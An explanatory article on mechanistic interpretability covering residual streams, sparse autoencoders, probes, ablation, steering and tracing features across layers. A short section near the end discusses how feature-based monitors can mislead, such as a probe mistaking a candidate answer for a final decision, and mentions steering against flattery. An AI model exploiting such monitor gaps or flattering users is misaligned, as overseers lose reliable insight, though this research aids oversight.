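# Features at One Layer and Computation Across Layers: What Interpretability Can Show About a Language Model's Processing

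## How does a language model process text layer by layer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. To produce a longer text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same internal structure but different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each layer does, and the resulting weights come with no explanation of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs by studying its weights and its activations, which are the values the network computes on a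 particular text.

Many of the field's methods examine a single layer. How much they can explain depends on how the layers pass information to one another.

### One token's way through the stack

A forward pass is one run of the text through all the model's layers, ending in a prediction of the next token. For example, if the text is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a sensible next token is "Bob". This text is nearly the same as the test sentence in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The prediction comes from the position of the last token, "to", so that is the position to follow.

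The model starts by looking up "to" in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. This vector, called the token's embedding, becomes the first value of the residual stream, which is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Before the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position, and nothing about Alice or Bob.

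Each layer then does two things, the first of which is attention. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector from the residual stream at each position it can draw on. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives each of those positions a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so scores of 2, 0 and 0 become roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. These weights form the attention pattern, which determines which earlier token positions the current position takes information from. The head also computes a value vector from each position, multiplies it by that position's weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an output matrix. In the example, a head that put most of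 its weight on "Bob" could bring information about that name to the position of "to". The attention pattern alone would not show what information the head had brought, because separate matrices determine which positions the head attends to and what it copies from them.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes second. It transforms the residual stream at each token position separately, so it moves no information between positions. One matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and another matrix returns the result to the original length. Researchers usually call the entries in the expanded vector neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a common view of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second writes associated knowledge back.

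Both parts add their output to the residual stream. With $h_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, $a_l$ for the attention output and $m_l$ for the MLP output, the whole update is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

The MLP gets its input after the attention output has gone in, so $m_l$ depends on $h_l + a_l$. (Real models also rescale the vector before each part reads it.) Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, use the same equation to define a layer's contribution, which is simply $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Applying the update over and over gives the state after all $L$ layers as one long sum:

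$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

Because each layer only adds to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer writes the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. The sum is hard to interpret, though, because the vector at layer 30 is a single list of numbers that doesn't show which earlier layer contributed which part.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the rescaled vector by an unembedding matrix. This yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the layers have processed the text correctly, "Bob" gets one of the highest probabilities.

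### Up the stack and along the text

Information therefore moves in two directions. At one position it moves up, from each layer to the next, through the residual stream. Between positions it moves through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones, since a mask blocks attention to anything further along in the text. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the attention channel as

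$$h_i^{\,l} \to h_j^{\,l+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

where the lower index is the position and the upper one the layer. Even when information crosses to a new position, it arrives one layer higher than it left.

In a single pass, later layers cannot send results back to earlier ones, either within a position or between positions. By the time a model generates a new token, every layer has finished processing the previous tokens. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) points out that attention in a shallow layer still cannot read the deeper layers' results, because it has access only to keys and values from its own depth. If a result first appears in the output of layer 20, layers 1 to 20 cannot read it at any later position.

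Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate this limit with a conversation about Fred, who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, first gave advice about footwear for a river bank, then said Fred was highly likely to find a cash machine there. Earlier experiments by Lepori and colleagues on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B, suggest an explanation. The representation of "bank" mixed both meanings in shallow layers and resolved to the river bank only in deep layers. When the model processed the later question, its shallow layers had no access to the resolved meaning. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models make this error much less often, but they still consider the architectural limit real.

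Results from higher layers can reach the lowest layer only through the token that the model outputs, which becomes input for the next pass. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that this token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Models that write out their reasoning step by step use this route, since a result from a higher layer is available to the lowest layer once it is in the text.

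In a model without a loop, the number of layers limits how many steps can be carried out one after another in a pass. Tirosh and colleagues tested this by training models to compute the combined effect of a list of permutations of five objects. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length. Their two-layer transformer solved lists of up to six permutations and was at chance from twelve on, even with eight times the usual training. A model with the same two layers plus a feedback channel, trained using the states of a recurrent network, solved every length up to sixteen and got 96% right at thirty-two. These were toy models with about two million parameters, and many tasks allow shortcuts that this one does not. Mozer and colleagues cite several trained models that collapse a chain of updates into far fewer steps.

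Unlike ordinary transformers, some newer designs relax the restriction. Looped transformers run the same layers several times within a pass, which adds depth, but information still moves only upward through the repeated layers. Other designs feed states from deep layers back to shallow layers at the next position.

### Features and superposition

Researchers interpret the numbers in the residual stream by looking for features, because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things and there is little reason to expect any one coordinate of the residual stream to mean something. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, or a learned unit that detects such a direction. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. How far an activation extends along the direction gives the strength of the concept, and when several concepts are present at once, their contributions add. If features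 1 and 2 have directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ and strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, their joint contribution is $x_1 f_1 + x_2 f_2$.

That definition needs the word "ideally" because "feature" is a useful term without a settled meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions and does not commit firmly to any of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) still finds no satisfactory formal definition, and it cites models in which some concepts do not correspond to single directions.

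A vector with 1,000 entries can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks kept more than two, with some interference between them.

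Suppose a model represents five features as evenly spaced directions in a plane. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the other two. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81 readings, and subtracting 0.31 beforehand removes the others. This works well as long as only one feature is active at a time. When several are active, the errors add up, so superposition is useful only for features that rarely occur together.

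### Splitting an activation with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

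Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Dictionaries usually hold 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, by Zhang and colleagues' count. Researchers freeze the language model, collect its activations on a large body of text and train the SAE to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term a sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$.

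Suppose an activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has four features, whose meanings are made up for this example. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, all the biases $b$ are zero, and the activation is $h = (3, -2)$.

| Feature | Direction | Score before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Legal language | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| Computer code | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
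| A question | (0, −1) | 2 | 2 |

The SAE has split the activation into two features, French text at strength 3 and a question at strength 2. The decoder computes $3 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0, -1) = (3, -2)$, which reconstructs the activation exactly. French text at 4, code at 1 and a question at 2 would give the same vector, because the extra 1 of French text cancels the code. But the penalty would be $7\lambda$ instead of $5\lambda$, so the loss favours the simpler description.

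The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact answer has a loss of 0.5. If both strengths shrink by 0.05, the reconstruction error rises to 0.005 and the penalty falls to 0.49, for a total of 0.495, so training moves the strengths toward the slightly wrong answer. Superposition causes errors too. French text at strength 3 together with code at strength 1 produces the activation (2, 0), for which the encoder outputs French text at strength 2 and no code.

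The features in a real dictionary come without names. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict the feature's strength on other texts. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual strength. Scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, so a description may fit well or hardly at all. Methods related to SAEs include crosscoders, which learn features shared by several layers, and transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input.

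### Circuits, ablation and steering

A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together carry out part of the model's computation. One well-known circuit uses attention heads in two different layers to continue repeated text. If "Bob Smith" occurs early in a text, a head in the lower layer records at the position of "Smith" that "Bob" came before it. When "Bob" appears again, a head in the higher layer uses that information to find the position of "Smith" and raises the score of "Smith" as the next word. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called the higher head an induction head. Among their small attention-only models, only those with at least two layers developed induction heads.

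Ablation means removing a component or feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measuring what changes. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active only on apostrophes. When they ablated it, the logit for "s" dropped most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words such as "let's".

Steering means adding a chosen direction $v$ to the residual stream during the forward pass to strengthen or suppress a behaviour, so that $h_l$ becomes $h_l + \alpha v$. It leaves the weights unchanged (*CircuitSteer*, 2026). Both interventions test causes, whereas a list of active features shows only correlations. But a change at layer 10 passes through every later layer before it reaches the output, and the size of the final effect does not show which of those layers carried it.

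## What can features at a single layer tell us, and what can they not?

An SAE for layer 10 turns the activation at that layer into a list of active features and their strengths. This single-layer snapshot doesn't show which earlier layers produced a feature, whether any later layer uses it, or how long it stays in the residual stream. It also misses anything that one layer added and another removed before layer 10, and anything that first appears after layer 10.

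### Two models with one snapshot

Suppose two models process the same token, and in both the residual stream starts with no component along a feature direction $d$. In model A, layer 1 writes $2d$ and layer 2 adds $d$. In model B, layer 1 writes nothing along $d$ and layer 2 writes $3d$. Both streams then have a component of $3d$ after layer 2, so they are identical at that point if they also agree in every other direction.

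| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 writes | $2d$ | nothing |
| Layer 2 writes | $1d$ | $3d$ |
| Strength after layer 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Strength after layer 2 with layer 1 ablated | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, we assume that layer 2 writes the same amount whatever layer 1 does. We can then tell the models apart by ablating layer 1, but not by any analysis of the activation after layer 2.

Suppose layer 3 reads the stream along $d$ with weight $w$, so it receives $3w$. If $w = 0$ and no other component reads $d$, the feature has no effect on the output. The SAE still lists it at strength 3, because its training loss has no term for what later layers do.

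Layer 3 could also write $-3d$, and a snapshot one layer higher would then lack the feature. Or layer 1 could write 5 units along another direction $e$ and layer 2 could write −5, which would leave no trace of $e$ after layer 2. In real models, the direction that represents a concept can also change between layers, so a feature that seems to have disappeared may only have changed direction.

### The residual stream as a complete state

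There is a good reply to this. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised single-layer methods in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, and a reader answered that a layer's activation contains all the information the model needs to make its prediction. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give a proof of this for standard transformers. Given the later weights, the residual stream at any layer $l$, taken over all $t$ positions, fixes the probabilities for the next token:

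$$\{h_1^{\,l}, h_2^{\,l}, \dots, h_t^{\,l}\} \;\longmapsto\; P(x_{t+1})$$

This follows because layer $l$ computes everything it adds to the stream from these vectors and its own fixed weights. The vectors therefore determine the stream at layer $l+1$, and the same argument applies at every later layer.

Qasim and colleagues ran SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers, on "What is the capital of Australia?" and on "What language is spoken in France?" At each layer in turn, they copied the residual stream from the first run into the second (an instance of activation patching). Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australia run. This result was almost guaranteed, because after the copy the same weights process the same numbers.

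So the snapshot can be a complete state, enough to determine the rest of the pass when combined with the later layers, but it doesn't show how the model reached that state. Models A and B are in the same state after layer 2 and will finish the pass identically if their later layers are the same, but they got there differently. The theorem also requires the exact vectors at every position and the weights of every later layer. A list of SAE features only approximates the vectors, often at one position, and includes no weights, so it doesn't show whether $w$ in layer 3 is 1 or 0.

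The completeness also ends with the next token. The pass for the token after that also needs the keys and values that every layer computed at the earlier positions. Software usually keeps these in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. For position $i$ and layer $l$ they are

$$k_i^{\,l} = R_i\, W_K^{\,l}\, \mathrm{norm}(h_i^{\,l}), \qquad v_i^{\,l} = W_V^{\,l}\, \mathrm{norm}(h_i^{\,l})$$

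where $R_i$ is a rotation that encodes the position. The stream entering layer 20 therefore fixes the keys and values of layer 20 and, once the later layers have run, of all layers above it. It doesn't directly supply those of layers 1 to 19. Qasim and colleagues write that one stored vector per token serves all layers, but by their own equations this works only for the vector at the bottom of the stack, from which one can rerun everything.

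When models A and B process a later position, attention in layer 2 reads the state after layer 1 at the earlier position. That state is $2d$ in model A and has no component along $d$ in model B. The two models can therefore predict the same next token but differ on the one after it, even though their snapshots after layer 2 were the same.

Someone with the model's weights can, in principle, also work backward from the states at one layer to the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. The proof assumes random initial weights, ordinary gradient training and smooth activation functions, and one can deliberately break the result, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. In billions of comparisons across six models,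 they found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm takes the states at one layer for all positions and tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. A follow-up, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), identifies efficiency as the remaining difficulty.

Someone who has recovered the prompt can rerun the model and record every layer, including the missing keys and values. This shows how the model produced the activation, but it relies on data from the other layers. The guarantee that the prompt can be recovered also applies to whole activation vectors, not individual features. Many prompts could produce the same feature at strength 3 through different computations, while the rest of the activation differs.

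### Which features the model itself uses

The post from Apollo Research raises a further problem, which remains even if the activation contains everything. An SAE may divide activations into features that describe them well but differ from the features that later layers use. The post calls the first "features of the activations" and the second "features of the model".

In one of its examples, a model represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. An SAE with four features could learn blue, red, square and circle, with two features active for every object, or it could learn one feature per object, with only one active. If all directions have length 1 and the colour directions are at right angles to the shape directions, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is $2\lambda$ under the first scheme and about $1.41\lambda$ under the second. Both schemes reconstruct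 the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, even though later layers read colour and shape separately.

In another example, an MLP with ten neurons learns to approximate $x^2$. The next step uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations, the weighted sum of neurons that approximates $x^2$, and the activations alone don't show which direction that is. One reader tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The second component came fairly close to $x^2$, but the reader didn't find it helpful for interpreting the network. Another reader recovered the right direction from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations and so carry information about the later computation.

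These toy cases don't show how often SAEs make this mistake on real models. In the comments, Apollo Research accepts that SAEs don't always learn combined features, since separate features can be sparser in larger spaces. On the logic alone, its narrower claim seems right to me that we can't tell from sparsity at one layer which division the later layers use.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

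One way to bring in the later layers is to compare a feature with the weights around it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each SAE feature as a pair of directions: the encoder direction $r$, which determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction $f$, which it contributes to the stream. For a token with embedding $e$ and unembedding vector $u$, they compute

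$$s_{\text{in}} = r \cdot e, \qquad s_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{norm}(f) \cdot u$$

A high $s_{\text{in}}$ means the token's own embedding tends to activate the feature. A high $s_{\text{out}}$ means the feature directly raises the token's logit. Like these scores, two further calculations require no text. They pass $f$ through the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads to find out whether the feature changes where a position attends or how much attention it receives.

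Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens resembled one another in spelling and in embedding, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. One such feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On the output side, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met this definition, averaged over layers. That share depends on the cutoffs they chose, but the pattern across layers held when they varied the cutoffs. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, semantic features were common near the first and last layers and rarer in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, the output-side share rose from almost zero to over 50% at the last layer, while the input-side share started high and became negligible after the first third of the layers.

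Ablation experiments then tested the predictions. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. In each test, removing features predicted from the weights to be important for a head's queries changed that head's attention at least 43 times as much, at the median, as removing matched features.

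This tells us much more than a list of active features, because it connects a feature to particular components that read it. But the calculations leave out MLPs and every attention layer after the next one, and they don't show which earlier layers produced the feature. The ablations used the text on which each feature was most active, so the effects on ordinary text may be smaller.

### Represented and used

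After a language model's last layer, the vectors at earlier positions may still encode a great deal about the text, but the model cannot use them to predict the next token because no attention layer remains to carry that information to the position where the prediction is made.

In other cases, it takes an experiment to tell whether a model uses the information in a layer. The usual first step is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the layer's activations. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets such as ([{}]) in the right order. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 in harder versions of the task, but removing the directions it relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking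 attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. However, further interventions on queries and keys indicated that depth and distance help determine where the attention goes, so the removal result does not show that depth is unused.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a property that the text never states, the conversation partner's level of expertise. They had the model play both sides of 28 conversations about research plans, with speakers ranging from a high-school student to a professor. A probe recovered the partner's expertise best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy (guessing would give 25%), and was close to chance by layer 40. They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one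 speaker's expertise and added the difference between their activations to one of the two runs. The effect at the last layer was 0.01 when they added the difference at layer 8 and 0.86 when they added it at layer 36, where 1 means that the difference arrived in full.

The result at layer 8 is good evidence that the signal the probe found at that position didn't reach the output from there, though later layers could gather the same information again from earlier turns of the conversation. The rise towards layer 36 is harder to interpret, because adding the whole difference makes one run's state at that position much like the other's, including everything unrelated to expertise, and few layers remain after a late change to overwrite it. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no comparable rise, but a random vector doesn't correspond to a coherent state of the model.

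A layer can matter to a model's output even when probes recover little from it. Huang and Chang, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects flipped the models' answers, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacing the activations had no effect.

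### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found a case where relying on one layer would give the wrong idea of the model's answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, they tested twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Across 10,000 prompts, the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

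Yet linear probes recovered the correct count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers, for words not in the probes' training data. They succeeded whether or not the model answered correctly. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information seems not to reach that position.

To find out what happened to the rest, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer. They averaged the results over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer shifted about 4% of probability away from the correct answer, the attention heads in the last layer another 9%, and the last MLP 8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the shift, about 7.5%, came from the last MLP. Larger and instruction-tuned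 versions had similar profiles.

Looking only at a middle layer would have suggested that the model was about to answer correctly, while looking only at the end could have suggested that it had never represented the letters. Both conclusions would be wrong, but the paper's claim that models frequently compute the correct answer and then suppress it also goes further than its evidence. The probes learned to extract a count from labelled examples, which doesn't establish that the model had computed one for its own use. And because the sample consisted of wrong answers, the wrong answer had to become the model's top prediction at some point, whether or not the model had suppressed a correct one. Results also varied widely between prompts, and the models were small ones from 2024, so the finding may not hold for current frontier systems.

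### What monitoring and steering require

Features at a single layer are enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. A monitor that raises an alarm when a certain feature is active has to predict the relevant behaviour on new texts. Developers can measure its misses and false alarms without knowing which layers produced the feature, or even whether the model uses it. They do need to know how far to trust the absence of an alarm. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, notes that the SAE's features may not be an exhaustive list.

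The claim that a monitor detects a decision depends more on the rest of the computation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines a probe that reads candidate answers from layer 20 while a model writes out its reasoning. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, the researchers replaced the layer-20 state with the state from just before it mentioned another. This had a large effect on which candidate came next, but changed the eventual answer in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% without the swap. A monitor at that position could therefore report the candidate about to be mentioned as the final choice. The researchers also tried to steer the answer along the probe's direction, but they drew no causal conclusion because their preliminary check failed, with no change in any of 400 answers.

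Steering can be tested by checking whether the output changes as intended. It requires features that affect the output, and a clear description of when a feature is active doesn't guarantee that the feature does. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that individual SAE features vary widely in their usefulness for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), separate features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and offer a method for finding the effective ones. This bears on a dispute over whether SAEs are worth using for steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that simple baselines did better, whereas *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAEs can beat them.

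The choice of layer also matters for steering. For behaviour that depends on the conversation partner, such as telling people what they want to hear, Okamoto and Sarti recommend steering in the second half of the network rather than at the layer where a probe best detects information about the partner. Developers can also find a suitable layer by trial and error. But if steering a feature at layer 50 reduced flattery, that wouldn't show that the model normally produces flattery through that feature, since a strong enough intervention can override behaviour that has a different cause.

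## Can one feature be followed across layers?

Running an SAE at every layer gives a set of features for each layer, but not the connections between them. Each SAE learns its own dictionary from its own random starting weights, so feature 512 at layer 10 has no particular relation to feature 512 at layer 11. To follow a feature across layers, researchers first need a rule for when features at two layers count as the same one.

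One rule counts features at two layers as the same if they point in the same direction in the residual stream. The other counts them as the same if they are active on the same text. The two rules can give different results. Suppose a feature for panic has the direction (1, 0) after layer 5, and layer 6 turns it to (0.6, 0.8) without changing which words it is active on. The activity matches perfectly, but the cosine similarity of the two directions is only 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Layer 6 could also reuse the direction (1, 0) for something unrelated to panic, and the first rule would then treat two different features as the same.

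Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, match features across layers by their activity. They contrast this with a 2021 method by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all layers and so matched features by direction. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) credits Yun and colleagues with first showing that shallow layers hold low-level features and deep layers hold more abstract ones. If that is right, many features will have no counterpart in much deeper layers, whether they are matched by activity or by direction.

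### Matching separately trained dictionaries

The approach that takes the least compute is to look for pairs of related features in existing SAEs. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, paired features by their activity. They ran GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on 10 million tokens and compared every feature with all 24,576 features at the next layer. For each pair, they computed the correlation between activation strengths, how often the later feature was active when the earlier one was (sufficiency), and how often the earlier one was active when the later one was (necessity). If the earlier feature is active on 100 tokens, the later one on 50, and both on 49, sufficiency is 0.49 and necessity is 0.98. The later feature might then be a specialised version of the earlier one. In one such case, a feature at layer 2 responded to "evidence"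 in court cases, economics and science, and a related feature at layer 4 responded only to evidence in court.

Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature at the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared there, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. One feature for panic continued from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. GPT-3.5's labels for it at different layers included instances of the word "panic", feelings of fear or distress, and a sense of urgency or crisis. Labels can therefore differ considerably even when a feature's activity hardly changes.

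Some connections looked like logic gates. When a layer-2 feature for Estonia was active, two layer-1 features, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, were almost always active too (necessity of at least 0.999). Layer 2 may have combined the two with an AND, but the same pattern would appear if it copied one of them and the other happened to be active at the same time.

A feature with no counterpart in the next layer's SAE may still be in the residual stream if that SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues checked for this by looking for the missing features in the part of the next layer's activation that the SAE had not reconstructed. They found no sign of these features, but they looked along each feature's old direction, so they could have missed a feature whose direction had changed between layers.

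Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match features without running any text. Their method, SAE Match, compares the SAEs' weights and looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total distance between decoder directions:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert f_i^{A} - f_{\pi(i)}^{B} \rVert^2$$

Here $f_i^A$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $A$. The researchers also included the encoder weights, although the decoder weights alone worked about as well.

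The vectors need rescaling first, because residual stream vectors grow longer with depth while the decoder directions stay about the same length. The SAEs, which Google trained on its Gemma 2 model, give each feature a threshold below which it counts as inactive, and these thresholds grow with the stream. Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and divide the encoder weights by it, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Two features with the same direction $d$ and thresholds of 2 and 4 then become $2d$ and $4d$, so the distance between them reflects the difference in scale.

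A second language model judged the pairs by comparing the features' labels. In the first layers, it rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that the early SAEs differ too much in how many features they activate at once, and that early features may be harder to describe. The low scores may also partly reflect the labels, as the panic feature shows. Another problem is that one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner even if no good one exists, so only a large distance between the two indicates a bad match.

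Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one rule. They take a feature in the residual stream after a layer and find the feature with the most similar decoder direction in each of three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. The similarities suggest where the feature came from.

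| Similar feature in the stream before the layer | Similar feature in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Carried over unchanged |
| Yes | Yes | Already present, then processed by the layer |
| No | Yes | Created by the layer |
| No | No | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer yields a flow graph for the feature. One graph for Gemma 2 2B began with a layer-12 feature for mentions of London. Earlier work had found that steering this feature strongly unexpectedly made the model write about fashion. The graph linked the London feature to fashion features in earlier layers, which is a plausible explanation for the steering result, but Laptev and colleagues arrived at it after they knew that result.

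They also checked which of the matched predecessors were active when a feature was. In Gemma, the most common result was that none were, which they attributed to sporadic activations or matching errors. After layer 18, fewer features seemed to come from the MLP alone and more from the residual stream, so the later layers may create fewer new features.

Comparing two decoders shows whether two features point the same way. It doesn't show whether the earlier feature would activate the later one, which depends on the later encoder. Laptev and colleagues credit Dunefsky and colleagues with an alternative that multiplies the decoder of one dictionary by the encoder of the next:

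$$M = W_{enc}^{\,l+1}\, W_{dec}^{\,l}, \qquad M_{ji} = r_j \cdot f_i$$

The entry $M_{ji}$ is how much one unit of feature $i$ raises the encoder score of feature $j$ if the layer in between doesn't change the residual stream. Suppose the earlier feature has the decoder direction (1, 0), and the later one has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder direction (1.2, 0.35). The two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but one unit of the earlier feature raises the later one's score by 1.2. This calculation leaves out the encoder's bias and threshold, and everything the attention heads and the MLP do between the two SAEs.

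### One dictionary for all layers

Features don't need to be matched across layers if all layers share a dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. Each feature then has the same direction at every layer, so one can follow it by recording the layers where it is active.

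Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at many layers. But for any single token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, since each layer only adds to the residual stream.

To measure this, they treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 7 for another, the variance is 4 over both tokens together and 0 for each token alone. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a feature's variance over all tokens was 54 to 88% of the total variance over all features. Its variance for a single token was about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens.

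One possible reason is that a concept's direction changes across layers, so a dictionary with fixed directions has to describe it with a different feature every few layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned map from each layer's activations to those of the last layer. The features' activity for single tokens then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed the same. They still regard this drift as a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs.

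### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary whose features are shared by several layers but can have a different direction at each. For the activations $a^l$ at one token position, the encoder adds up evidence from all layers $l$ and the decoder reconstructs each layer separately:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{enc}^{\,l}\, a^l + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\,l} = W_{dec}^{\,l}\, z + b_{dec}^{\,l}$$

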